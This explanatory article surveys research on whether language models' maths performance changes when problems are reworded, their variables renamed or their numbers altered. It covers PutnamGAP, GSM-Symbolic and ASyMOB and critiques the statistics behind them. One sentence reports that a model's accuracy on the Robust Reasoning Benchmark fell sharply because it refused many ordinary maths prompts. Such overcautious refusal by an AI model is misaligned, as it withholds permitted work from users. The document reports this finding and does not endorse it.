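# Sensitivity of language models to notation, variable names and wording in mathematics

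## What does it mean for notation not to matter in mathematics?

The content of a mathematical problem is the quantities, the relations between them and the question to answer. Its surface form is the letters, symbols, order, wording and layout used to write it down. Many changes to the surface form leave the content unchanged. For example, a quadratic equation has the same roots whether its variable is called x or t, and a student who can solve one version can normally solve the other.

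Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes respond differently to two mathematically equivalent versions of a problem. Researchers study this by rewriting a problem whose answer they know and comparing a model's output on the two versions. The size of the difference depends on the model, the kind of rewrite and how carefully researchers measure it. Researchers disagree about whether every such difference is a fault.

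### One problem in several forms

Here is a short problem:

> Let x and y be real numbers with x + y = 10 and x − y = 4. Find xy.

Adding the two equations gives 2x = 14, so x = 7, y = 3 and xy = 21. The table lists six changes to the text, five of which leave the answer at 21.

| Change | New text | What stays the same | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable renaming | Let p and q be real numbers with p + q = 10 and p − q = 4. Find pq. | Every relation and the question | 21 |
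| Swapped sides | Let x and y be real numbers with 10 = x + y and 4 = x − y. Find xy. | Both equations, since equality works in either direction | 21 |
| Reordered premises | Let x and y be real numbers with x − y = 4 and x + y = 10. Find xy. | Both conditions, since neither relies on the other | 21 |
| Distractor | Let x and y be real numbers with x + y = 10 and x − y = 4. A third number z equals 6. Find xy. | The original conditions and the question | 21 |
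| Reworded instruction | Let x and y be real numbers with x + y = 10 and x − y = 4. Determine the product of x and y. | The conditions and the quantity to find | 21 |
| Changed number | Let x and y be real numbers with x + y = 12 and x − y = 4. Find xy. | The method of solution | 32 |

An equivalent rewrite changes the surface form of a problem but leaves the mathematical content, and therefore the answer, the same. The simplest case is variable renaming, which replaces every occurrence of a variable with the same new name, one not already in use. For example, replacing y with x in x + y = 10 and x − y = 4 gives x + x = 10 and x − x = 4, which no number satisfies. A new name can also conflict with a standard symbol, because e can be a variable or Euler's number, and i can be an index or the imaginary unit, depending on context.

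Logicians call two expressions alpha-equivalent if they differ only in the names of such placeholders. Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, give the example of λx.x + 1 and λy.y + 1, which are two ways of writing the function that adds one to its input. If the answer contains a renamed variable, it has to change too. If the question had been "find x", the renaming would change the answer from x = 7 to p = 7.

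How similar two texts look is a poor guide to whether they mean the same thing. *MAMUT* (Drechsel, Reusch and Herbold, 2025) presents a program that generates true and false variants of well-known formulas as training material for models. One of its starting formulas is (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b². Replacing a and b with c and d gives (c + d)² = c² + 2cd + d², which is equivalent even though it shares no letters with the original. Changing only the last b to a gives (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + a², which is wrong.

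Ordinary language needs the most care. Someone might rewrite the example as "Two real numbers add up to 10 and differ by 4. Find their product." The answer is still 21, but the problem no longer specifies which number is larger, so a follow-up question about the first number would have no definite answer. The paraphrasing rules in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) illustrate how strict a researcher has to be. They forbid changing a constant, a quantifier or the direction of an inequality, adding or omitting a step, and even correcting a mistake in the original. They also forbid renaming variables and reordering steps, so only the wording varies.

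Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, count two statements as equivalent only if permitted steps lead from each one to the other. For example, x > 1 implies x > 0, but x > 0 does not imply x > 1, so replacing the first condition with the second loses information even though the step is valid.

By that standard, a distractor (a sentence or number that the answer does not need) is a borderline case, because the text about z contains a fact that the original lacked. Researchers test distractors alongside the other rewrites because the problem still contains everything the solver needs and the correct answer is the same.

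Changing the numbers can make a problem harder. If 10 becomes 10.7 and 4 becomes 4.9, the same method leads to 7.8 × 2.9 = 22.62, and a model may do worse just because the multiplication is harder. Studies that change several things at once make it similarly hard to tell what caused a drop in performance. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) was motivated partly by this concern about GSM-Symbolic, an earlier benchmark whose variants alter both the content and the solution of a problem. The newer test set varies only the wording and keeps the numbers, the logic and the answer.

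Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, also distinguish the two kinds of change. Alongside pure renamings, they test rewrites that preserve the plan of a proof but alter its setting. In a 1938 competition problem about the best shape for a buoy, they replace two cones with one. The same five-step plan still works, but the best ratio of height to radius rises from about 0.89 to about 1.55. A model that fails on this version may have trouble carrying a plan over to a new setting, but notation did not cause the failure, because the problem itself has changed.

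### How a model gets from the text to an answer

A language model does not receive a problem as an equation. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are short pieces such as words, parts of words or single characters, and looks up a list of numbers for each token. Training sets those numbers. From them the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This is next-token prediction. (The same probabilities show how expected a piece of text was: its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, is low when the model found it likely.)

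The variables x and p enter the model as different tokens, represented by different numbers, and nothing in the standard design makes them interchangeable. Işık and Li point out that a model needs some way to tell two variables apart, but relying on a particular name works against treating all names alike. Order raises a similar difficulty. Drechsel and colleagues note that 2ˣ and x² can consist of the same tokens in a different order, yet mean different things. The expressions x + y and y + x also differ only in token order, but they are equal. A model has to learn from its training which reorderings change the meaning.

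Models do better on many problems when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to produce a long chain of thought. In a school problem that appears in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find how many she sold altogether. A chain of thought works out 48 / 2 = 24 for May, then 48 + 24 = 72 in total. The model predicts each step from text that includes the earlier steps, so an early mistake can make all the later steps wrong.

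A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for comparing models, and accuracy is the share of them that a model gets right. For problems with a short answer, the scoring program often just checks whether the final answer matches the stored one. Four names come up repeatedly in this field:

- GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, according to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021).
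- AIME is a three-hour American school competition with 15 questions, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer; the organiser is the Mathematical Association of America (MAA).
- Putnam is a six-hour competition for North American undergraduates, so hard that the median score in 2025 was 2 points out of 120, by the figures in the MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026).
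- Lean is not a benchmark but a proof assistant: a language for writing definitions and proofs, with a small core program that, as the Lean reference manual explains, does nothing except check them.

A formal prover is a model that writes proofs in a language like Lean. Each proof is checked automatically and either passes or fails, so readers don't have to judge whether it merely looks convincing.

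### What AI can do in mathematics in late 2026

AI has now solved famous open problems. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. He found it working with Anthropic's model Claude, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and he wrote no conventional paper. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), within a day several independent checkers had accepted the proof and two separate tools had confirmed that it proves exactly the theorem stated in Lean's standard library. OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September,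 and 722 mathematics papers in October. After the October release, seven specialists in formal proof wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems". A lower score on reworded school problems therefore can't show that language models are unable to do mathematics. It is still unclear what their remaining sensitivity to surface form shows, and whether it matters in practice.

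Hao and colleagues observe that the best models score close to the maximum on the standard benchmarks, and that some of the problems have leaked into training data. A high score therefore does not show whether a model got a problem right by reasoning through it or because it was trained on the text. Testing the model on an equivalent rewrite of the problem can help distinguish these cases.

### Sensitivity, brittleness and invariance

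Suppose a model solves the original problem by finding x = 7 and y = 3 and multiplying them. On a rewritten version, it might change only its style and answer "21" without showing any working. It might instead change its method, using the identity (p + q)² − (p − q)² = 4pq to get 100 − 16 = 84 and conclude that pq = 21 without finding p or q, which is arguably an improvement. On the version with the distractor, it might multiply all three numbers and answer 7 × 3 × 6 = 126, which is the only error among these outputs.

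Sensitivity here means any systematic difference in a model's output between two equivalent forms, whether in style, method or answer. The term is neutral, whereas brittleness is sensitivity that someone has judged to be a defect, typically because it turns correct answers into wrong ones. A benchmark that scores only final answers will miss most changes of style and method.

The word "systematic" matters because models usually pick their tokens partly at random. Suppose a model solves each of two versions of a problem with probability 0.7, so the rewrite has no effect on its chances. If a researcher runs each version once, independently, one answer will be right and the other wrong 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Showing that the rewrite caused a difference therefore takes repeated runs or a large set of problems, not a single pair of contrasting outputs.

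A model is invariant if it responds equally well to all equivalent forms of a statement. Olejniczak and colleagues define this precisely for formal provers, using s(T) for the probability that a proof the model generates for statement T passes Lean's check. The model has success invariance if s(T) = s(T′) whenever T and T′ are equivalent. This has to hold for each statement, not just on average, because a model might solve 70 problems out of 100 in both wordings, but not the same 70.

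Success invariance allows a model to use different methods on different versions of a problem. Işık and Li set a stricter requirement, that the whole output on a renamed problem be the original output with the names replaced and nothing else changed. To measure how close a model comes, they use a score that an earlier paper introduced. They give the model n renamed versions of a problem, translate each output back into the original names, and count the number of distinct outputs, u. The score is 1 − (u − 1)/(n − 1). With ten versions, the score is 1 if all the translated outputs are identical, 0 if they all differ, and about 0.78 if three are distinct. A model could solve every version correctly and still score badly because it used different methods.

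Which of these standards a model should meet depends on how one interprets its sensitivity to surface form. On one reading, the sensitivity is brittleness that developers should remove, because only the content determines the answer. On the other, communicative reading, authors convey their intent partly through surface form, so responding to it can be appropriate. Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues propose this second reading as the Communicative Math Hypothesis in *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math*. They give the example of 3x + 9 and 3(x + 3), which are equal for every x but, in their view, convey different things to a reader. They want models to respond to such differences while still giving correct answers.

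## Does renaming the variables change whether a model solves a problem?

Renaming the variables in university competition problems usually lowers a model's accuracy by a few percentage points, though names that describe the quantities hardly lower it at all. The most detailed evidence comes from PutnamGAP, a test set in which Hao and colleagues renamed the variables in 1,051 Putnam problems in four different ways. They also report that, after a renaming, the typical model fails about 40 percent of the problems it had solved before. This more alarming figure comes from the same runs as the accuracy drop and is easy to misread.

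### Early tests with symbols and code

In 2023, Li and colleagues found that programs for matching theorems with their proofs were sensitive to changes in symbols. Meadows and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in derivations when they changed the variables to Greek letters. Results were more encouraging for AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, where consistent renaming hurt larger models less than smaller ones.

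Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, found the opposite trend with a harsher test. In the programming language Python, the built-in function `len` returns the length of something and `print` displays it. The line `len, print = print, len` swaps the two names, after which `print(x)` returns the length of x. The researchers put a similar swap in front of each of 1,000 functions from public code, then compared the probabilities that a model gave to two continuations, one that followed the swap and one that incorrectly used the names in their usual sense.

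Every model tested this way assigned a higher probability to the wrong continuation than to the correct one every time. In two families, Meta's OPT and OpenAI's GPT-3, the gap was wider for larger models. Chat models did little better when they had to pick the correct program from a pair. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right less than 4 percent of the time, and two early Claude models were right 10 to 18 percent of the time.

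The two trends are compatible because a swap is a much more unusual change than an ordinary renaming. In almost all existing code `len` means length, and a larger model has learned that association more firmly. A fresh name has no established meaning that conflicts with its new one. All of these models are several generations old.

### How PutnamGAP renames a problem

The 1938 buoy problem shows how the test set works. The buoy consists of a cylinder and two equal cones, all of the same height, and the task is to find the shape with the greatest volume for a given surface area. The standard solution uses r for the radius, h for the height, V for the volume and S for the surface area, which gives V = (5/3)πr²h. The table shows this formula after each kind of renaming.

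| Kind of name | Name for S | Volume formula |
|---|---|---|
| Original | S | V = (5/3)π r² h |
| Descriptive | surfacearea | volume = (5/3)π radius² altitude |
| Unrelated words | landscape | calendar = (5/3)π monument² daybreak |
| Misleading | corevolume | surfacearea = (5/3)π perimeterlength² depthvalue |
| Garbled | asdfghjk | mnbvcxza = (5/3)π qzxwvtnp² yrklsfhd |

OpenAI's model o3 proposed the names, and a program rejected any already in use and made the substitutions. Constants such as π and e stayed as they were.

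All four kinds of name in PutnamGAP are long. It has no version that replaces one letter with another, such as r with t, which is the renaming a textbook author would be most likely to make. The descriptive names still allow a comparison, because they are long but keep the meaning clear.

The buoy problem also shows a weakness of the test set. The variables r, h, V and S appear only in the solution, which the model does not receive. The model therefore gets the same question in all four "renamed" versions, and any difference in its answers can only be due to chance. Hao and colleagues do not say how many problems are like this. If there are many, the average drop understates the effect of renaming on the rest.

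### What the new names cost

Hao and colleagues gave every version once to each of 18 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Other language models graded the answers, with very strict instructions for the 803 problems that ask for a proof. The test set also includes "kernel rewrites", which keep the plan of the proof but change the setting and the answer, like the one-cone version of the buoy. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by each of six models.

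| Model | Original | Descriptive | Unrelated | Misleading | Garbled | Kernel rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 75.2 | 74.3 | 72.8 | 72.9 | 63.5 |
| Grok 4 | 60.1 | 59.0 | 56.6 | 55.9 | 55.2 | 45.5 |
| o3 | 51.5 | 52.8 | 47.6 | 49.5 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| o4-mini | 41.5 | 43.0 | 38.3 | 38.5 | 40.4 | 29.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5 | 23.0 | 22.2 | 21.7 | 21.4 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

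Descriptive names did not change any model's score by a statistically significant amount at the 5 percent level, although 14 of the 18 models scored slightly lower. The other three kinds of name lowered most models' scores by 1 to 5 points. Misleading names lowered scores about as much as garbled ones, so a false hint seems to be no worse than no hint.

The researchers report a median accuracy drop of 2.1 points for what they call the strongest surface family (one of the four kinds of renaming) and 10.3 points for kernel rewrites. The accuracies they list for individual models give somewhat larger medians, about 3 and 12 points. On either set of figures, a kernel rewrite lowers accuracy four or five times as much as a renaming.

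Some of that gap exists because many kernel rewrites are harder problems. Hao and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compare each original with its kernel rewrite without access to any results. It rated 487 of the rewrites harder and 537 equally hard. On those 537 pairs, kernel rewrites lowered accuracy by an average of 3.4 points and the worst kind of renaming lowered it by 2.0. The models had solved fewer of these originals, so they had less accuracy to lose, but the kernel drop was also smaller relative to the original score, at about 16 percent compared with about 35 percent on the full set. Changing the setting still lowers accuracy more than changing the names, but the difference is much smaller than on the full set.

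### Why a 40 percent loss rate can go with a 2-point drop

The 40 percent figure is a loss rate. Let b be the number of problems that a model solves in the original form and fails after the rewrite, and let s be the number that it solves in both forms. The loss rate is

b / (b + s),

the share of the originally solved problems that the model fails in the new form. Across the 18 models, the median is 40 percent for renaming and 70 percent for kernel rewrites.

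Suppose a model solves 500 of 1,000 original problems. After a renaming, it fails 200 of those 500 but solves 180 that it had failed before. Then b = 200 and s = 300, so the loss rate is 200/500, or 40 percent. The number of solved problems falls only from 500 to 480, a drop of 2 percentage points, because it includes the 180 gains that the loss rate leaves out.

Chance variation between runs can produce a high loss rate even when renaming has no effect. The model in the earlier example solves either version of a problem with probability 0.7, so its loss rate would average 30 percent with no change in accuracy. Interpreting the 40 percent requires knowing the loss rate between two runs with the original names.

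Hao and colleagues do not report that baseline. In the closest test in their appendices, they ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash three times on 87 original problems and their kernel rewrites. It solved 38, 38 and 35 of the originals. The totals are stable, but the researchers do not say how many problems changed from right to wrong between runs, and they did not include the renamed versions in this test.

The descriptive names provide a rough substitute. When the researchers pooled the results of all 18 models, the loss rates were:

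- 30.0 percent for descriptive names
- 33.6 percent for unrelated words
- 35.7 percent for misleading names
- 35.7 percent for garbled names

Descriptive names barely change accuracy, so gains must offset nearly all of the 30 percent loss seen with those names. Most of that loss is probably ordinary variation between runs. If so, the less helpful names add only about 4 to 6 percentage points to the loss rate, which fits the small drops in accuracy much better than 40 percent.

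Retests also suggest that chance plays a role. Four of the models retried renamed problems that they had failed after solving the originals. With the same new names and no help, they solved 23 to 27 percent of these problems, depending on the kind of name.

Results on easy problems vary less by chance, so the effect of renaming is easier to see. Hao and colleagues renamed the variables in ALG514, a set of 514 algebra word problems, and tested one model that solved 93.6 percent of the originals. With unrelated words as names, the model failed 24 problems it had solved before and solved 10 it had failed. With garbled names, it failed 35 and gained 13. The loss rate, meaning the share of originally solved problems that the model then failed, was only about 5 percent with unrelated words and 7 percent with garbled names. Yet accuracy fell by 2.7 and 4.3 percentage points, about as much as on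 the Putnam problems, and both drops are statistically significant. The loss rate mostly reflects how uncertain the model's success was before renaming, so it is a poor way to compare the effect of renaming across easy and hard problems.

Other studies count losses in a similar way. *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) swapped the names of the characters in 341 GSM8K problems, and three small models went from a right answer to a wrong one on 18 to 27 percent of them. The models always chose the most probable next token, so repeating the same text should give the same answer. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a slight change to the text can turn a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. The count leaves out changes from wrong to right, so it doesn't measure how far accuracy fell.

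### What the failed solutions look like

Hao and colleagues also tried to find out how solutions go wrong after a renaming. They took a model's solution to a renamed problem, restored the original names, and measured its overlap with the same model's correct solution to the original problem. They defined overlap as the number of distinct tokens that occur in both solutions, divided by the number that occur in at least one. The median overlap was 0.48 when both solutions were correct, and about 0.2 for solutions to different problems.

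On renamed problems, failed solutions overlapped less with the model's earlier correct solution than successful ones did. This was true for all 72 combinations of model and kind of name, and the average difference was 0.75 standard deviations. When the researchers instead measured overlap with the expert solution from the test set, the difference was 0.23 for renamed problems and 0.35 for kernel rewrites. They conclude that a model that fails a renamed problem has departed from its own earlier solution, whereas a model that fails a kernel rewrite has departed from the expert's plan.

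This evidence is weaker than it looks. Two correct solutions to a problem tend to share intermediate results and the final answer, so a wrong solution will usually overlap less with a correct one than another correct solution would, whatever caused the mistake. Failed second runs with the original names might well show the same pattern. The comparison with kernel rewrites is also incomplete. Kernel rewrites change the mathematics, so the model has no earlier solution to compare with its new one, and there is no equivalent of the 0.75 figure for them.

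Some failed answers contain hardly any mathematics. The researchers called an answer a collapse if it had fewer than 200 characters or was less than a quarter as long as the model's original solution. When the variables had misleading names, 63 percent of Claude Opus 4's failures were collapses, compared with 2 percent when the names were descriptive. Most other models had far lower rates.

The second attempts described above were part of a larger experiment in which the researchers also gave the models the opening of a solution, written with the new names and cut off at the first equation. In one version the opening came from an expert solution, and in another it came from the model's own correct solution to the original problem. The table shows the percentage of lost problems that the four models then solved.

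| Rewrite | No help | Start of own solution | Start of expert solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 26.7 | 31.4 | 44.1 |
| Unrelated | 22.8 | 30.7 | 41.3 |
| Misleading | 24.8 | 30.1 | 37.6 |
| Garbled | 23.6 | 22.7 | 35.3 |
| Kernel rewrite | 15.8 | not possible | 23.3 |

The expert opening clearly helped with renamed problems. The model's own opening made little difference, and across all the renamings its advantage over no help was not statistically significant. If the models had failed because they lost track of the new names, an opening that already used those names correctly should have helped more. The automatic translation was imperfect, though. In one problem it renamed the variable a as "coefalpha" and also changed "a randomly chosen point" to "coefalpha randomly chosen point". The expert opening helped because of its approach to the problem, such as a good choice of coordinates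 or the general form of the answer. That would probably help with the original wording too, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of names.

The researchers also conclude that an expert opening repairs failures on renamed problems but has limited effect on kernel rewrites. For kernel rewrites, 15 problems were solved only with the expert opening and 6 only without it, or 2.5 to 1. For renamed problems, the figures were 90 and 28, or 3.2 to 1. The kernel result is not statistically significant, but it rests on far fewer cases and also favors the expert opening.

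In a small pilot study, researchers tested the effect of names more directly by telling o3 to translate garbled names back into ordinary symbols before solving each problem. On 100 problems, its accuracy rose from 48 to 58 percent. A longer instruction, which also required a written summary of the renaming, raised it to only 53 percent. Neither gain is statistically significant. If the first gain replicates, the short instruction would more than offset the 4.7-point drop that garbled names caused in o3's accuracy on the full set.

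### Larger drops in related benchmarks

Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025), in *Putnam-AXIOM*, report a much bigger effect. They collected 522 Putnam problems whose final answers a program can check, and wrote code that generates new versions of 100 of them. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 41.9 percent of the original set, and its accuracy fell by 19.6 points on the new versions. The other 18 models also did worse, ten of them by a clear margin. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had memorised published problems.

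The 19.6 points combine the effects of renaming and other changes. In 63 of the 100 problems, the code changes the variable names but not the numbers. In the other 37, it also changes constants, which changes the answer. The researchers also reworded the problem statements.

PutnamGAP offers a partial check because it contains nearly all of the same source problems. Renaming alone lowered the scores of Hao and colleagues' 18 models by an average of 2.7 points on the 518 problems that the two collections share, and by 1.8 points on the remaining 533. The two tests used different models, but new names seem unlikely to account for most of a 20-point drop.

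Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2025), in *ASyMOB*, add symbols to a problem instead of replacing them. For example, they turn the integral of x²eˣ into the integral of x²e^(Fx), where F is a constant. Integration by parts solves both, but the second requires carrying F through every step. They generated more than 35,000 variants from 100 starting problems in calculus and related subjects. The average success rate was 74.6 percent on the starting problems and 46.8 percent on the full set.

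The strongest models' scores fell much less. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94 percent on the starting problems, 79 percent on those with extra symbols and 78 percent overall, while GPT-4o-mini scored 43, 27 and 12 percent. An extra constant adds algebra as well as notation, so these drops do not measure only sensitivity to surface form.

Two kinds of variant in ASyMOB leave the answer unchanged. In one, every added symbol becomes the number 1, so that x²eˣ turns into something like 1·x²e^(1·x). Shalyt and colleagues found that even this lowered success rates, in some cases by half or more, although it made some expressions only 3 or 4 percent longer. This is the clearest case of brittleness in the benchmark. The other kind replaces the symbols with expressions that equal 1, such as sin²(−Ax) + cos²(Ax). On these variants, success rates without code fell from 40 to 9 percent for GPT-4o and from 95 to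 85 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models could simplify each expression on its own, but doing so within a longer problem is extra work.

### Renaming tests on newer models

Hao and colleagues tested one newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on a sample of 100 problems. For each type of renaming, 85 to 87 problems had usable results for both the original and renamed versions. Accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points with descriptive names, 4.7 with unrelated words, 8.0 with misleading names and 11.8 with garbled ones. With garbled names, the model solved 40 of 85 problems instead of 50. Only this drop is statistically significant by itself (p = 0.021), and it would not remain so after a standard correction for four comparisons. The drops are larger than the median drops for the 18 older models, so this test gives no sign that newer models are less sensitive to renaming. But the sample is small,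 and the model attempted each version only once.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, tested eight models on AIME problems, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. One of their 13 rewrites wraps terms in meaningless labels, so that p becomes 3(p) and "number" becomes 2(number). All the models handled this kind of substitution relatively well. Averaged over all 13 rewrites, many of which scramble the text much more severely, accuracy fell by only 3 percent for GPT-5.4 and 8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 52 percent for Claude 4.6 Opus, mainly because the model refused to answer many of the prompts. The label test is gentler than PutnamGAP because the old name remains visible inside the new one and the prompt includes a key that explains each label.

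### When a name carries information

In some tasks, renaming a variable removes information that the model needs. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) reports experiments in which five language models predicted the value of one variable from the values of others. The models predicted much better with correct names than with anonymous ones. In one setting, correct names raised R², a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect, by 0.299. About a third of that gain disappeared when the researchers rescaled the data, because part of the information in a name is the usual size of the quantity.

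Shuffling the names of the input variables removed most of the benefit. The rest came almost entirely from the name of the variable to be predicted, which was still correct. When the researchers replaced that name too, using names from an unrelated field, the predictions were about as good as with anonymous names. Similarly, misleading names did no more harm than garbled ones in PutnamGAP. But anonymous names leave the prediction task with less information, whereas a well-posed Putnam problem states everything the solver needs to know about its variables.

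## Do new names and numbers in a word problem lower scores?

Changing the names of people and objects in school word problems hardly affected the average scores of 2024 models. Changing both names and numbers typically lowered scores by about 6 percentage points. The best-known evidence comes from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that Apple researchers built from GSM8K and presented as a sign that language models do not really reason. Two re-analyses found that the drop could be due to chance for most individual models, and that the new problems contain larger numbers, which probably explains part of the drop.

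### How GSM-Symbolic rewrites a question

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 questions from GSM8K's test set into templates. A template keeps the question's sentences but has blanks for the numbers and for names of people, foods, places or currencies. Each blank has a set of permitted values, and extra conditions keep the problem sensible, for example by requiring a whole-number answer. A program then fills in the blanks at random and works out the new answer.

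In one template, a woman collects toys for her nephew. The question gives the total number of toys and the number of each kind except bouncy balls, which the solver has to find. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) lists the ranges allowed for the numbers, and *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reprints a version in which the woman is named Valeria.

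| Quantity | Original | Range in the template | Valeria version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building blocks | 31 | 5 to 100 | 71 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5 to 100 | 47 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5 to 100 | 30 |
| Total | 62 | 100 to 500 | 238 |
| Bouncy balls (answer) | 14 | 85 to 200 | 90 |

The method is the same in both versions: 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14 and 238 − (71 + 47 + 30) = 90. Because the answer changes, the Valeria version is not an equivalent rewrite.

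Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 versions of each question, which gave them 50 test sets of 100 questions. Each model saw eight solved examples before every question. The software always chose the most probable next token, except with two OpenAI models.

### What the 25 models scored

Four of the 25 models were from OpenAI and the other 21 were open models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). All are now several generations old. Twenty-two of the models had a lower average score on the new versions than on the original 100 questions, and the median drop was 5.9 points. The table shows some of the scores next to those Długosz and colleagues got when they repeated the test on 20 of the open models. "Tuned" marks a model with extra training to follow instructions.

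| Model | Original, 2024 | New versions, 2024 | Original, rerun | New versions, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | – | – |
| Gemma 2 27B, tuned | 92.0 | 88.3 | 90.0 | 87.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, tuned | 88.0 | 82.1 | 87.0 | 79.4 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 60.0 | 39.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 50.0 | 25.6 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| Gemma 7B, tuned | 33.0 | 25.6 | 31.0 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.0 | 74.6 | 55.0 | 47.4 |
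| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 74.0 | 74.6 | 77.0 | 69.9 |

The largest drop in the 2024 results, for Gemma 7B, and the largest gain, for Llama 3 8B, look like mistakes. Each model has exactly the same score on the new versions as its tuned counterpart, and the same standard deviation across the 50 test sets. Three other pairs of models in the original results match in the same way. Different models are very unlikely to agree so exactly on 5,000 questions, so the most likely explanation is a copying error. In the rerun, Gemma 7B's drop almost disappeared and Llama 3 8B's gain became a loss.

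Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed the names and the numbers separately. When only the names changed, the models' original scores were close to the middle of the range of new scores. When the numbers changed, scores were lower and varied more. *AbstRaL* (Gao, Bosselut and colleagues, 2025) used the same templates to test the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The model solved 87.0 percent of the original questions, 87.5 percent with new names, 84.4 percent with new numbers and 82.4 percent with both. The names of people and foods seem to matter even less than the names of variables in Putnam problems.

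Scores also varied between the 50 test sets, with more than 12 points between the best and worst for Gemma 2 9B. They varied even when only the names changed, which Mirzadeh and colleagues found striking because they would not expect this of a pupil who understood the mathematics. Scores fell further when they added more conditions to a problem, or an irrelevant remark (the GSM-NoOp test). They concluded that the models' reasoning is fragile and may be closer to sophisticated pattern matching than to true logical reasoning. They also suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into training data, which would have inflated the original scores.

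### How much of the drop could be chance?

Suppose a model solves 85 of the 100 original questions. If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the standard error of a score on n questions is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.85 × 0.15/100) ≈ 0.036,

or 3.6 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it runs from roughly 78 to 92 percent. If the model then averages 82 percent on the new versions, the 3-point drop is smaller than one standard error. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 40 percent of the time. On all 1,319 questions in GSM8K's test set, the interval would be only about 2 points either way.

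Mirzadeh and colleagues found statistically significant differences for most models because they treated each model's original score as exact. They compared it with the average of 50 new scores, which typically vary by about 3 points from one to the next. That average is accurate to about 3/√50 ≈ 0.4 points, so even a 1-point drop looks significant. But the original score comes from a single set of 100 questions, so it is uncertain by about 3 points, like each of the new scores.

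Ivanova and colleagues repeated the comparison with a test that allows for uncertainty in both scores. Only three of the 25 models (Gemma 7B, Phi-2 and an early tuned version of Mistral 7B) did significantly worse on the new versions, and one, Llama 3 8B, did significantly better. Two of these four results are the ones that look like copying errors.

They also showed that the variation between test sets is no larger than chance would produce. Scores vary most when a model is right about half the time, so harder questions will usually make a good model's scores more variable as well as lower. This can happen without any change in how the model reasons.

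In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but rejected the assumptions. In their view, a true reasoner should either solve every renamed version of a question or fail them all. Gemma 2 9B failed some renamed versions of questions that it had solved in their original form.

That is evidence that models are sensitive to names, but not that new names lower accuracy. Average scores with new names stayed close to the originals, so gains must have offset most of the losses, as they did with descriptive names in PutnamGAP.

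### What a consistent drop across models adds

A drop too small to be convincing for one model can be convincing if many models show it. If the new versions were no harder, each model would be about as likely to do better on them as worse. The probability that seven independent models would all do worse would then be about (1/2)⁷, or less than 1 percent.

The 25 models are not independent, however, because many belong to the same family and share training data and methods. Ivanova and colleagues therefore chose seven models that were as unrelated as possible and tested the size and direction of their score changes together. The drop was just significant with the largest model from each family (p = 0.047) but not with the smallest (p = 0.078). They call this weak evidence of a real decline.

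Even if every model scored lower on the new versions, that wouldn't establish the cause, because all the models answer the same questions. If the new versions involve harder arithmetic, all the models will tend to do worse, whether or not they are sensitive to wording. Testing more models can't remove that bias, or the bias that arises if the original questions leaked into most models' training data.

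The toy template shows how new numbers can make the arithmetic harder. The original total of 62 and answer of 14 are both below the permitted ranges, so the template can never produce the original question. Ivanova and colleagues used separate addition tests to estimate how often a model would get all three calculations right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1 percent with the template's ranges and 86.6 percent with ranges closer to the original numbers. That 4.5-point gap is nearly as large as the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For the tuned Llama 3 8B, the gap was only 0.8 points. Larger numbers could therefore matter, but a single template can't show how much.

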